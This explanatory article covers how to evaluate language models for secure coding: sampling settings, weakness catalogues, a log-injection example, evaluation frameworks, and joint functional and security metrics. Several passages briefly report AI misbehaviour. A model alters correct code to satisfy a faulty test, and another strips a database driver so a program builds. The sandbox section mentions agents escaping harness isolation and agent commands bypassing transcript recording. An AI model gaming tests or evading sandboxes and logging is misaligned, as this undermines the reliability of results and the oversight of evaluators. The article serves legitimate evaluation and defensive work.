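# Evaluating large language models for secure coding: what to measure and how to keep the comparison impartial

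## What does choosing a language model for secure coding involve?

Secure coding means writing or repairing software so that it works and gives an attacker no weakness to exploit. Large language models, which generate text after training on very large collections of writing and source code, now do a growing share of this work. Developers use them to complete a line, write a function, fix a bug or change a whole project. Some models are paid services whose inner workings the vendor keeps private. Others have "open weights", meaning anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own hardware. Where a flaw could let an intruder in, an organisation choosing a model needs to know how often each candidate writes code that works but is not safe.

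### How a model produces code

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one and adds it to the text, and then the model computes the probabilities again. Many recent models write out reasoning this way before they answer. This process doesn't include a security check on the code unless someone adds one.

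The picking is usually random to some degree, so the same prompt can yield a secure program on one run and an insecure one on the next. Two settings control how random it is. Take a point in a program where the model gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (the numbers are invented). The first setting, temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

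p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. The other setting, top-p, excludes unlikely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and picks only from that group. With top-p at 0.8, the first two tokens stay because their probabilities add up to 0.9, and the third can no longer occur.

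A low temperature and a low top-p both favor likely tokens, whether or not they lead to secure code. A low temperature and a top-p of 0.8 help if the safe way to continue the program starts with the token at 0.6, but if it starts with the token at 0.1, the temperature makes it rare and the top-p rules it out. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) explained in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* that an early coding assistant gives the completion that best matches the code before it, which need not be the best code by any other standard. If an insecure habit is very common in the public code used for training, the insecure version may well be the likely one.

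An evaluator has to distinguish between two kinds of coding work, code generation and program repair. *LLMSecCode* (Rydén, Schiller and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Chalmers University of Technology about software for comparing models, covers both. In code generation, the model writes a program from a description of what it should do. The model is free to choose its own approach, and any flaw in the result is one it introduced. In program repair, the model starts with a program that has a bug or a security flaw. It must find the flaw (unless the prompt points to it), remove it and leave everything else working. A patch that deletes the faulty feature stops the attack but also breaks the program. Older repair tools follow fixed rules and mostly handle simple bugs. One example is SapFix, which Meta used on production systems of millions of lines each. Interest in language models comes partly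 from the hope that they can handle harder cases.

### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and a one-line example

Security specialists distinguish weaknesses from vulnerabilities. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a numbered catalogue of weakness types called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Its *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in software or hardware that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw that results from a weakness and that someone can exploit, causing harm. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a list of particular vulnerabilities in particular products. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, each CVE identifier refers to one specific vulnerability, so that everyone discussing it knows they mean the same thing.

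CWE has an entry for writing user input into a log without cleaning it, and the discovery that a particular release of a web server does this could become a CVE record. A function that a model has just written belongs to no released product and has no CVE number, so tests of generated code mostly use CWE types. Researchers often call such code "vulnerable" when they have established only that it contains a weakness. Pearce and colleagues, for instance, state that they did not examine whether anyone could exploit what they found. CWE entries also overlap. In the same paper, a few lines of C that ask for the length of a shopping list and reserve memory for it without checking the number fall under at least five entries, so a count of weaknesses depends on how the evaluator classifies them.

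Log injection (CWE-117) shows how small the difference between working and secure code can be. The first Python function below logs a user's message. The second is the same function with the vulnerability fixed.

```python
# Works, but insecure
def record(log, time, msg):
    log.write(f"[{time}] Received: {msg}\n")

# Repaired
def record(log, time, msg):
    msg = msg.replace("\r", "").replace("\n", "")
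    log.write(f"[{time}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

For an ordinary message such as "hello", both functions write the same correct line, and a test that sends "hello" passes both. Now suppose that a user sends "hello", then a newline character, then the text "[09:15] Received: backup finished". The first function writes this:

```
[09:14] Received: hello
[09:15] Received: backup finished
```

The attacker forged the second message, and an administrator reading the log cannot tell it from a real entry. The second function strips the newline, so everything the attacker typed stays on one line under the true time. According to MITRE's *CWE-117* entry, a forger can cover their tracks, implicate someone else, or corrupt the file so that automatic log processing fails. In the worst case, the attacker can use the injected text to attack the program that reads the log.

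Removing newlines is the smallest repair, but not the most thorough. *pyscg-0022*, a rule in the Open Source Security Foundation's guide to Python, accepts only usernames made of ordinary letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. When a name fails the check, the program logs the attempt with the newline turned into visible characters, which keeps the evidence. MITRE likewise advises developers to define acceptable input rather than rely only on a list of bad characters.

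The example is realistic. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) inspected code from several vendors' models and found the same omission across them, in lines almost identical to the first function above.

### The Copilot study of 2021

In June 2021 GitHub released Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. By August, Pearce and colleagues had tested the security of its suggestions in a well-known early study. They wrote 89 short, unfinished programs, each designed so that a naive completion could contain one particular weakness. Most of the weaknesses came from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous. The researchers requested up to 25 completions of each program and obtained 1,689 usable ones. They checked these with CodeQL, a static analyser (a tool that looks for weaknesses in source code without running it), and by hand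 where CodeQL could not judge. About 40% contained the weakness in question. Taking only Copilot's top-ranked suggestions would hardly have helped, since 39% of those were vulnerable.

One part of the experiment kept the task the same and varied the text around it. The task was to delete an email address from a database, and the weakness was SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. With the standard prompt, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable. When the file already contained another database function, none of 18 completions was vulnerable if that function was secure, and 17 of 18 were if it was insecure. Adding the words "in a secure manner" to the comment did not help, since 10 of 25 completions were vulnerable. The researchers doubt that such small samples from a single task support firm statistical conclusions, but the difference between 0 and 17 out of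 18 is unlikely to be due to chance.

People still cite the 40% figure, but it describes a 2021 product several generations behind current models. Even for that product, it does not measure how much code was insecure in everyday use, because the researchers chose situations where mistakes were likely. Other choices lowered the figure. The researchers looked for only one weakness per program, though many programs had others, and they gave unfinished code the benefit of the doubt. They also did not check whether the programs did what the prompt asked. A completion that updated a database record when the prompt asked to delete it counted as secure if it had no injection flaw. The study therefore showed that insecure code was common under risky conditions, but not which of two assistants produced more code that was both useful and safe.

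### Why functional leaderboards cannot settle the choice

People choosing a coding model usually look at a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by how often their code passes tests. HumanEval, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench are well-known sources of such rankings. Their tests are functional, meaning that they supply an input and check for the right output or behaviour. The log function passes such a test with or without the flaw, because the flaw appears only on inputs the tester didn't think to include.

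Most functional tasks are also algorithmic puzzles, as Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *CWEval*, a benchmark that tests function and security on the same program. These puzzles seldom involve opening files, starting processes or handling sensitive data, so a model has almost no opportunity to write anything exploitable, and adding security tests would change little. Peng and colleagues also observe that users notice and throw away code that does not work, but often miss vulnerabilities in working code, especially if they are developers without security training. A functional leaderboard therefore measures failures that a team would probably have caught anyway.

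Models that write better code also write safer code to some extent, so coding ability is a partial guide to security. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that in all seven model families they followed, the newest main model produced working and secure code on the first attempt more often than the oldest. But more capable code sometimes has new weaknesses. On one task, earlier models wrote code that searched a text for a plain string. The newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated the search string as a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text to match. This makes the search more flexible, but it also lets an attacker submit a pattern that ties up the computer.

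Ranking models by security alone can mislead a buyer as badly as ranking them by function alone. In 2024 tests by Rydén and colleagues, DeepSeek Coder 33B Instruct came first in generation and repair, solving up to 78.7% of one set of generation tasks. Llama 2 7B Chat, a much smaller general-purpose model, came first in security, with no vulnerability found in 76.5% of its responses. This result is weaker evidence against the leaderboards than it looks, because both models are now outdated and a response without vulnerabilities may not work. Peng and colleagues mention the extreme case of a function that does nothing and so contains nothing to exploit.

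### What exactly is the buyer choosing?

The question "Which model is safest?" can refer to three things. The first is the bare model, which takes a prompt and returns code that the evaluator tests unchanged. The second is the model inside an agent harness, the software that lets it read a project's files, run commands and revise its own work. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are examples. The third is the whole development process, in which people review the code, automatic scanners check it, and it must meet company rules before it goes into use.

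The result for the log function could differ in each setting. A bare model that writes the insecure version has failed. The same model in a harness might run a scanner, get a warning and add the missing line, though that depends on the scanner. OpenSSF's guide lists a CodeQL check for log injection but none in Bandit, another widely used tool for Python. If a company's own logging library escapes newlines, an injected newline might never reach a log file, whichever model wrote the call.

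A score for one of these objects is therefore weak evidence about the others. Santos de Moura and colleagues queried models directly and asked them to write single functions, because in a test of a complete platform nobody can tell whether a change comes from the model or from the components around it. That design is right for comparing models, but it doesn't show how they behave inside an agent. The 40% in the Copilot study describes the product rather than the underlying model, because Copilot decided which lines of the user's file to send to the model and how to rank the answers, using methods that GitHub did not disclose. An organisation that will only use a model through one particular agent has good reason to test that combination, while one that builds its own tools first needs results for the bare model.

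Rydén and colleagues organised the selection problem around three research questions, which apply to any of these objects although their own software mainly tests models that a user can run locally:

1. Which functionality can streamline the evaluation?
2. What should the evaluation measure?
3. How can an evaluator attest that the process is impartial?

The first question is practical because a buyer may have dozens of candidates and several collections of tasks, each model needs prompts in its own format, and checking every answer by hand would take too long. The log function shows why the second is difficult, since a measure has to capture both that the code works and that the attack fails. The third arises because whoever runs a comparison also picks the tasks, the prompts, the sampling settings and the tools used to score the answers, and any of these may suit one model better than another.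 Rydén and colleagues propose, among other safeguards, checking that their results are close to those of reliable outside evaluators. Such agreement is a good sign that the software works as intended, but two evaluators who use the same tasks and prompts can agree closely and still favour the same model.

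## What must an evaluation framework be able to do?

Rydén and colleagues answered their first question by building a program, also called LLMSecCode, and publishing its source code. Two existing tools came close to what they wanted. One, lm-evaluation-harness, offered more than 60 academic benchmarks but none for secure coding or program repair. The other, Meta's security test suite CyberSecEval, supported ready-made models only if a paid service hosted them. LLMSecCode includes CyberSecEval and runs models on the user's own machine. Any program that compares models must carry out most of the same steps, and a fault in one of them can lower a model's score even when the model wrote good code.

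### From configuration file to stored results

A run starts with a configuration file, where the user lists the models and datasets (collections of tasks) and sets the sampling options and the number of answers per task. The file also gives the locations of outside tools, such as CodeQL and the Java versions that some repair tasks need.

The program then loads the first model into memory, runs every dataset on it, unloads it and moves on to the next. The models come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Rydén and colleagues had one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, too little for the larger models at full precision, so they ran every model in quantised form. Quantisation stores each of a model's internal numbers in fewer bits, in this case four, which saves memory but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

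Before a task reaches the model, a chat template puts it into the format used in the model's training. Llama 2's format has special tags around the user's request, while DeepSeek Coder's has a plain heading above it. Models are sensitive to such markers, so the wrong template could make a good model score poorly. The prompt inside the template has four parts in a fixed order: a statement that the model is a coding assistant, a description of the job, a request for the answer in a code block, and the code to complete or repair.

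Models often surround their code with explanation, which would break the tests. LLMSecCode therefore keeps only the first code block in a response, marked by three backticks at each end. If it finds no block, it tests the whole response. The same rule applies to every model, but it fails when a model spreads a program over several blocks. It would also fail if a model quoted the insecure log function shown earlier and gave the repaired version in a second block, because only the insecure version would be tested.

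This clean-up can determine most of a model's score. *SALLM* (Siddiq, da Silva Santos and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework for Python that also takes the first code block. It then restores the opening lines of the task if the model left them out, and removes whatever follows the finished function. Across five models, all now outdated, these rules raised the average share of answers that compiled from 15% to 75%. For GPT-4, the share rose from under 1% to 89%, mostly because the rules removed the prose around its code. However, removing everything after the finished function could also delete a helper function that checks the input, if the model placed it last.

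LLMSecCode checks the extracted code for syntax errors and runs the dataset's tests on it. It saves the responses and their scores in separate files for each pairing of model and dataset.

### Adding tasks

Datasets differ in how they store their tasks and in what counts as passing. HumanEval has 164 Python problems with functional tests. SecurityEval has Python tasks built around particular weaknesses, and answers are scanned with Bandit and CodeQL. To accommodate both, LLMSecCode has a "dataset class", a code template with two functions for the user to fill in. One function fetches the tasks and turns them into prompts, and the other marks each of the model's answers as passed or failed.

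A team could add the log function this way. The first function would supply the description of what `record` should do, and the second would call the model's version with "hello" and then with a forged log line. The paper's sample code, however, gives each answer only a single pass or fail. To tell whether an answer failed because it did not work or because the attack succeeded, a team would have to record the two results separately.

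LLMSecCode runs CyberSecEval as a complete package with its own prompts and configuration, not through the dataset class. Features that depend on changing the prompt or the test therefore don't apply to CyberSecEval.

### Letting the model correct itself

A developer who sees an error message usually sends it back to the assistant. LLMSecCode can imitate this with a "correction chain". When an answer fails, the program sends the model the original task, the failed answer and the test errors, and asks for a new version. In the paper's example, a model uses Python's `math` module to compute a product without importing it, so the next prompt includes the error that `math` is not defined. The user sets the maximum number of rounds. Rydén and colleagues built this feature but did not test it, though they suggested that telling a model which CWE its code contained might lead to safer code.

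*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) tested a loop of this kind on the 119 tasks of CWEval. The model writes one functional test and one security test before it writes any code. If the code fails either test, the model gets up to two chances to repair it. The system keeps a repair only if it passes a test that the old version failed and still passes every test that the old version passed.

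The loop helped a little. Five models wrote 2,975 programs, and the system kept a repair for 291 of them. According to CWEval's tests, 71 of those repairs made a program both working and secure, while 11 broke or weakened a program that had been both. The share of programs that were working and secure rose from 89.4% to 92.1% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 65.0% to 66.2% with Qwen3-Coder-30B. Most of the improvement was ordinary debugging, since 66 of the 71 programs hadn't worked before the repair. Some of the losses came from bad tests. One test wrongly required a directory listing to include the directory's own name, so the model changed correct code to add a made-up entry.

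LLMSecCode's correction chain shows the model results from the tests that decide its score, because the chain's error messages come from the dataset's own test suite. Al Mamun and Uddin never showed the model such results. If a message names the weakness, the model learns what to fix, which a developer who hadn't noticed the flaw could not have told it. An evaluator who uses correction chains should therefore take the feedback from separate tests and report the first-attempt score alongside the corrected one.

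### Varying the sampling settings

Rydén and colleagues state two formal functional requirements for the framework. The first, R1, is that a user can change the model's parameters during an evaluation and see the effect on different tasks. To show that this matters, they ran CodeLlama 7B Instruct and DeepSeek Coder 6.7B Instruct on HumanEval. They started from a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95, which earlier research had found to work well for code generation, and then lowered one setting at a time. The table shows pass@1, the probability that a single answer passes the tests, and pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten answers does.

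| Temperature | Top-p | CodeLlama pass@1 | CodeLlama pass@10 | DeepSeek pass@1 | DeepSeek pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.95 | 35.4% | 51.2% | 78.7% | 87.8% |
| 0.56 | 0.95 | 37.8% | 57.9% | 75.0% | 91.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 31.1% | 62.2% | 73.8% | 90.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.665 | 36.0% | 52.4% | 73.8% | 88.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 37.8% | 40.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% |

Raising the temperature from 0.32 to 0.8 lifted CodeLlama's pass@10 by 11 points. Rydén and colleagues summarise the effect of the settings as a difference of over 10%, but changing top-p moved the same score by 22 points. In the bottom row, where top-p was 0.38, nine extra attempts added only 2.4 points, probably because CodeLlama's ten answers to a task were so alike. More randomness makes the answers differ, so at least one is more likely to be right, but it tends to make any single answer slightly worse. The best settings for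 a developer who accepts the first suggestion would therefore differ from those for a system that generates ten programs and keeps whichever passes.

DeepSeek stayed far ahead of CodeLlama at every setting, so in this experiment the settings changed the scores but not the ranking. HumanEval also has no security tests. Siddiq and colleagues ran a broader experiment, with 100 security-related tasks and six temperatures from 0 to 1, and found that the ranking changed. At temperatures up to 0.4, GPT-4 was the best of five models at writing working code. At 1.0, GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher chance of getting at least one of five answers right, 54.8% against GPT-4's 52.9%. No model was consistently best on their security measures across the temperatures. The winner of a comparison can therefore depend on the temperature used.

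These models are now outdated, and R1 has since become harder to meet. Santos de Moura and colleagues wanted to test all their models at a temperature of 0.8, but the service that provides GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini accepts only 1. Al Mamun and Uddin could not change the temperature of Claude Sonnet 5.5 either. Some services now offer a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. A framework should now let the user vary any setting that can be changed, and should record the ones the vendor has fixed.

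### Varying the prompt

The second requirement, R2, is that a user can customise a task's prompt before a run and observe the effect. Rydén and colleagues gave the same two models the 121 available SecurityEval tasks with four different prompts. Their plan mentions ten attempts per task, but the published results use one answer per task, generated with greedy decoding. Each percentage is the share of answers in which the scanners found no weakness.

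| Prompt | CodeLlama 7B | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a function for this problem | 50.4% | 45.5% |
| 2. The same, but naming Python | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| 3. The same as 2, plus a request for secure code | 48.8% | 44.6% |
| 4. Complete the following function | 47.1% | 49.6% |

The prompt that worked best for each model was the worst for the other. The ranking also depended on the prompt, with CodeLlama ahead by more than 12 points on prompt 2 and DeepSeek ahead by 2.5 on prompt 4. The samples are small, and CodeLlama's best and worst results differ by 11 tasks and DeepSeek's by seven. Even so, a ranking that changes when the evaluator rewords one sentence is a poor basis for a purchase, so a framework should make it easy to run several prompts and report the spread of results.

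Neither model did best when asked for secure code. Rydén and colleagues had expected results to improve from prompt 1 to prompt 3, because each prompt contains more information than the one before. They suggest that prompt 3 may have caused problems in extracting the code, since both models gave their longest answers to it. SecurityEval also doesn't check whether the code works, and an answer containing only prose passes because a scanner can find no flaw in it.

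Such instructions look somewhat better in tests that check both function and security. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that across six models on CWEval, a plain security instruction increased the share of working code that was secure without materially changing how much code worked. But the benefit was uneven. In the paper's JavaScript results, the instruction raised the security score from 40.2% to 44.6% but lowered the functional score from 59.8% to 54.5%, and the share of tasks whose code passed both stayed at 34.8%.

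Al Mamun and Uddin found a similar trade-off when they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks. When they prompted for security as well as function, the share of secure programs rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, while the share of working programs fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that were both secure and working hardly changed, from 86.7% to 87.9%. The evaluator should decide whether to include such an instruction based on how the organisation's developers will prompt the model.

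### What a framework needs in 2026

LLMSecCode was built when a typical test sent one prompt to a small model and got one short answer. Current models reason at length, run commands and are often accessed through a paid service that can change what it delivers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework developed with Meridian Labs, is a useful comparison because its developers still update it frequently. The table lists the functions a framework for choosing a coding model needs, and how LLMSecCode and Inspect provide them.

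| Function | LLMSecCode (2024) | Inspect (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Vary model settings | Yes, for local models | Yes, where the provider allows it |
| Customise prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Add tasks | One class loads and tests them | Separate dataset, solver and scorer |
| Isolate generated code | No component described | Docker, Kubernetes and other sandboxes |
| Set output budgets | Cap on the length of an answer | Caps per model call and per task |
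| Run agents | No | Built-in and external agents |
| Identify the model | Name of the downloaded model | Name requested, and the model served if the provider reports it |
| Log cost | Tokens and speed | Tokens, and dollars if the user enters prices |
| Keep a record | Responses and scores | Model calls, tool calls and scores, with a viewer |

**Isolated execution.** A security test runs untrusted code and deliberately attacks it. If a model writes a function that passes user input to the operating system, a successful attack executes a command on the machine running the test. Rydén and colleagues mention closed environments among their ethical considerations, but do not describe any part of the program that creates one. Siddiq and colleagues ran each program in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. Al Mamun and Uddin used a new container for every program,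 with time limits and no internet access.

Isolation can also make good code fail. One of Siddiq and colleagues' functional tests fetches a real user profile from GitHub, so a correct program would fail it offline. Libraries can cause failures too. In one of Al Mamun and Uddin's tasks, a Go program failed to build in the environment that guided repairs. The model removed a database driver to make it build, and the program then failed CWEval's tests. An evaluator should therefore run the reference solutions in the sandbox first and provide local stand-ins for any outside services.

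Agents need sandboxes that do more than run Python functions. The UK AI Security Institute found that existing sandboxes might execute Python safely but block an agent's access to the internet or the file system, so it built its own set for Inspect. The harness can still let an agent escape while moving files between the sandbox and the host computer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) records several fixes for such problems in October. One release made Docker sandboxes block writable access to the host's folders by default. The next stopped Inspect from unpacking archives whose contents an agent controlled on the host, where they could have filled the disk.

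**Output budgets.** Rydén and colleagues capped answers at 400 tokens for HumanEval and their main SecurityEval run, and at 2,000 for the hardest repair tasks. Siddiq and colleagues allowed 256 tokens, or 512 for the GPT models because those models explained their code. A current model may use more than 512 tokens before it writes its first line of code. CWEval's standard limit of 2,048 tokens was also too low for reasoning models, so Santos de Moura and colleagues raised it to 65,536, or 32,768 for two models that could not handle as much text.

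If the cap is too low, an unfinished program fails a functional test. But a test that only scans for weaknesses may count an answer as secure if it stops before the code begins, because there is nothing to find. Limits also affect agents, which can use extra computation to try more approaches. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that evaluations with fixed budgets can underestimate agents' capabilities, especially those of newer agents. Its experiments covered several fields, including software engineering and cybersecurity, but did not specifically measure how secure the agents' code was.

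Inspect sets separate limits on the length of one response and the total a model may use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* describes caps on tokens, time, turns and cost. An agent that reaches a cap still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect". The evaluator should report how many attempts reached a cap, so that readers don't mistake running out of budget for writing bad code.

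An evaluation framework must support coding agents, which change files in a project over many steps and may finish with a message that contains no code. The evaluator therefore has to test the state of the project after the agent stops. LLMSecCode requires a single response with a code block in it.

Inspect divides an evaluation into a dataset, a "solver" that produces the answer and a "scorer" that judges it. The solver can be a single call to a model, Inspect's own agent or an outside product such as Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI. Evaluators can therefore run the same tasks and security tests on a bare model and on the agent that developers will use, and see what the agent adds. Some adaptation is still necessary, because a scorer that reads a text answer will not find code in a file the agent has changed.

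An evaluation framework must be able to pin the version of each model it tests. A downloaded model stays the same as long as the user keeps the files, but a hosted model can change without changing its name, so an evaluator needs a dated version. Santos de Moura and colleagues list a snapshot date for each of the 32 models they evaluated, name the version of the software that ran the open-weight ones, and state which models they quantised and how.

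Requesting a particular model version doesn't guarantee that the provider uses it. Some services pass a request to another model if the first one refuses, and routing services may choose among several models. If the service reports which model answered, Inspect calculates the cost of the request at that model's rates, and an evaluator can exclude answers from the wrong model.

The harness version also needs to stay the same throughout a comparison. Inspect had eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026, and the last fixed a bug that had cut off long responses from Google's Gemini models. A team that tested Gemini before the fix and a competitor after it might have blamed Gemini for the harness's error.

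**Cost logging.** LLMSecCode records how many tokens a model generates and how fast, which is enough for someone running models on their own hardware. With paid models, the price can limit how thorough a test is. Santos de Moura and colleagues had a budget of US$600 to generate 95,200 programs with eight models through paid services, or at most about 0.6 cents per program.

The output cap is a poor guide to the final bill. At US$10 per million output tokens, the price for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Inspect's sample price list, 100 answers to each of CWEval's 119 tasks would cost about $7,800 if every answer used all 65,536 tokens. Under the old limit of 2,048 tokens, the maximum would be about $240. Most answers use far fewer tokens than the cap allows, so a buyer can work out what a model costs per secure program only from a log of the tokens used. The log must also be accurate. In October, Inspect's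 developers fixed an error that undercounted usage when one call led to several billed requests.

**Full transcripts.** LLMSecCode saves the responses, so someone could read the answers to prompt 3 and check whether extraction was the problem. For an agent, the evaluator needs a transcript of every model call, command and result as well as the final answer, to tell, for example, whether the agent ignored a security scanner's warning or never received the file it needed. Inspect keeps such a transcript, including the request IDs that providers assign, and has a viewer for it. Its developers are still fixing gaps in the record. Two fixes in late October 2026 stopped logged messages from changing when an agent later edited them, and stopped agents' commands from bypassing the recording.

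Inspect provides the tools to run a comparison and more than 200 ready-made evaluations, but a team choosing a coding model still has to decide on the tasks, tests and settings. It should also check the defaults, because Inspect's standard fact-checking scorer has the model under evaluation grade its own answers unless the user names another model. For secure coding, a scorer that runs the code would be better.

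## How should working code and secure code be scored together?

One approach is to give each model separate scores for working code and secure code. Rydén and colleagues did this with nine models, allowing each a single attempt per task. DeepSeek Coder 33B Instruct ranked first for working code. Llama 2 7B Chat ranked first for security but was the weakest of the nine at writing and repairing code. Its security result came from CyberSecEval's Instruct test, which prompts models for code and scans their replies for insecure patterns.

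These two models fit a wider pattern. The better a model did on HumanEval, the worse it generally did on SecurityEval, and within each family the larger versions did worse on the Instruct test than the smaller ones. Rydén and colleagues had predicted this pattern because neither security test checks whether a reply solves the task, so a weak model can pass with prose or useless code. The pattern therefore may not mean that more capable models write more dangerous code, but this explanation was speculation, and they did not measure it. They suspected the same cause when their 4-bit versions of Code Llama scored better on the Instruct test than Meta's researchers had reported for the full models.

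In SALLM, Siddiq and colleagues found the same problem. Of the five models they tested, StarCoder was the least likely to produce vulnerable code but also the worst at producing working code, with scores that averaged 15.5%.

### Pass rate and pass@k

The pass rate is the share of answers without a fault. What counts as a fault depends on the dataset. In SecurityEval it is a scanner warning, and in llm-vul, a set of Java repair tasks in LLMSecCode, it is a failed test. Two pass rates are comparable only if they come from the same checks.

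The measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes, allows for several attempts. An evaluator could estimate pass@3 by generating three answers per task and counting the tasks with a success, but the result would depend heavily on which three answers came up. The usual method is to generate a larger number of answers, n, count the c answers that pass, and work out what share of all possible groups of k answers contains a success:

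pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n answers, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. If fewer than k answers fail, every group of k contains a success and the task scores 1.

When five of ten answers pass and k = 3, the simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.875, while the formula above gives 0.917. The simpler formula is too low on average over many repetitions of an experiment. Statisticians call the formula above unbiased because its average is correct. With one answer per task, as in LLMSecCode's ranking, pass@1 is the pass rate.

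### Measures of security alone

Siddiq and colleagues adapted this idea to security with two measures. The first, vulnerable@k, is the probability that at least one of k answers is vulnerable. It uses the same formula, with the number of vulnerable answers in place of c, and a lower score is better. The second, secure@k, is the share of tasks for which all k answers are free of detected vulnerabilities. If a model gives three answers to each of ten tasks, and all three are clean on six of the tasks, its secure@3 is 60%. When the test classes every answer as either vulnerable or clean, secure@k is on average 1 minus vulnerable@k, so the two measures give the same information.

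More attempts raise pass@k but make these security scores worse. A model with one vulnerable answer in ten has a vulnerable@1 of 0.1 and a vulnerable@5 of 0.5. The higher score is a sensible warning for a developer who might take any of five suggestions. But a model that always returned an empty function would have a perfect security score.

To score whether code works as well as whether it is secure, Siddiq and colleagues took the harmonic mean of pass@k and secure@k. The harmonic mean of two numbers a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which stays low if either number is low. CodeGen-2.5-7B scored highest of their five models on this measure, although GPT-4 wrote the most working code.

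The harmonic mean still doesn't show how many of the working programs are also secure. Suppose 70% of a model's answers work and 60% are secure. The share that are both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, but the harmonic mean is 65%, which is above the maximum. This always happens when the two rates differ, because the harmonic mean lies between them and the overlap can't be larger than the smaller one.

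### Scoring both on the same program

The remedy is to run both kinds of test on each program. CWEval, by Peng and colleagues, defines two measures that do this. The first, func@k, is pass@k computed on the functional tests alone. The second, func-sec@k, is the probability that at least one of k answers to a task passes both the functional and the security tests on its own.

For task i, let pᵢ be the number of answers that work and bᵢ the number that both work and are secure. Then:

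func@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − pᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

func-sec@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − bᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

Santos de Moura and colleagues report two further measures, which they take from an earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues. The functionality-security gap is func@k minus func-sec@k. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working answers that fail the security test, or (p − b)/p. Here p is the number of working answers and b is the number that also pass the security test, both totalled over a group of tasks, such as all tasks in C or all tasks about log injection. If no answer in the group works, the rate is undefined.

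Code counts as "working" here if it passes the functional tests. Santos de Moura and colleagues call such code "functionally plausible", because tests can miss bugs. Code counts as "secure" if it resists an attack on the one weakness the task was designed to test, even if it has other flaws.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives ten answers to each of two tasks. The first task is to extract files from an archive, where a careless program lets an attacker write files outside the intended folder. Eight answers work, and five of those are secure. The second is the log function from earlier. Six answers work, but none removes the newline, so none is secure.

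For k = 1, each task's score is simply the share of its answers that pass:

- func@1 = (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70
- func-sec@1 = (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25
- gap = 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45

For k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three answers. Only two archive answers fail the functional tests, so any three include a working one and the archive task scores 1. Four log answers fail, so 4 of the 120 groups contain only failures and the log task scores 1 − 4/120 = 0.967. Five archive answers are not both working and secure, so the archive task's func-sec score is 1 − 10/120 = 0.917, while the log task's is 0.

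| Measure | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| func@k | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| func-sec@k | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Functionality-security gap | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Of the 14 working answers, 9 are insecure, so the conditional vulnerability rate is 9/14, or 0.64. When every task has the same number of answers, this rate multiplied by func@1 equals the gap at k = 1. Here 0.64 × 0.70 is 0.45.

The overall gap grew between k = 1 and k = 3 even though the answers are the same. On the archive task it shrank from 0.3 to 0.08, because three attempts usually include a secure one. On the log task it rose from 0.6 to 0.97, because extra attempts only raised the chance of getting at least one insecure answer that works. The gap at k = 1 is the chance that a single answer works but is insecure, whereas at high k it measures how many tasks a model can do only insecurely.

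### How many attempts should the score allow?

A score at k = 1 represents the case where a developer accepts the first completion, which Santos de Moura and colleagues consider typical. They also report scores at k = 50, calculated from 100 answers per task, to estimate whether a model can produce a working and secure solution at all.

The choice of k can change which model looks best. Peng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024 that is now outdated, in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At k = 1, the 70-billion version had the highest func-sec score, 39.6%, followed by the 405-billion version at 36.2% and the 8-billion version at 26.5%. At k = 50, the 405-billion version led with 64.4%, and the 8-billion version scored 60.3%, less than two points behind the 70-billion version.

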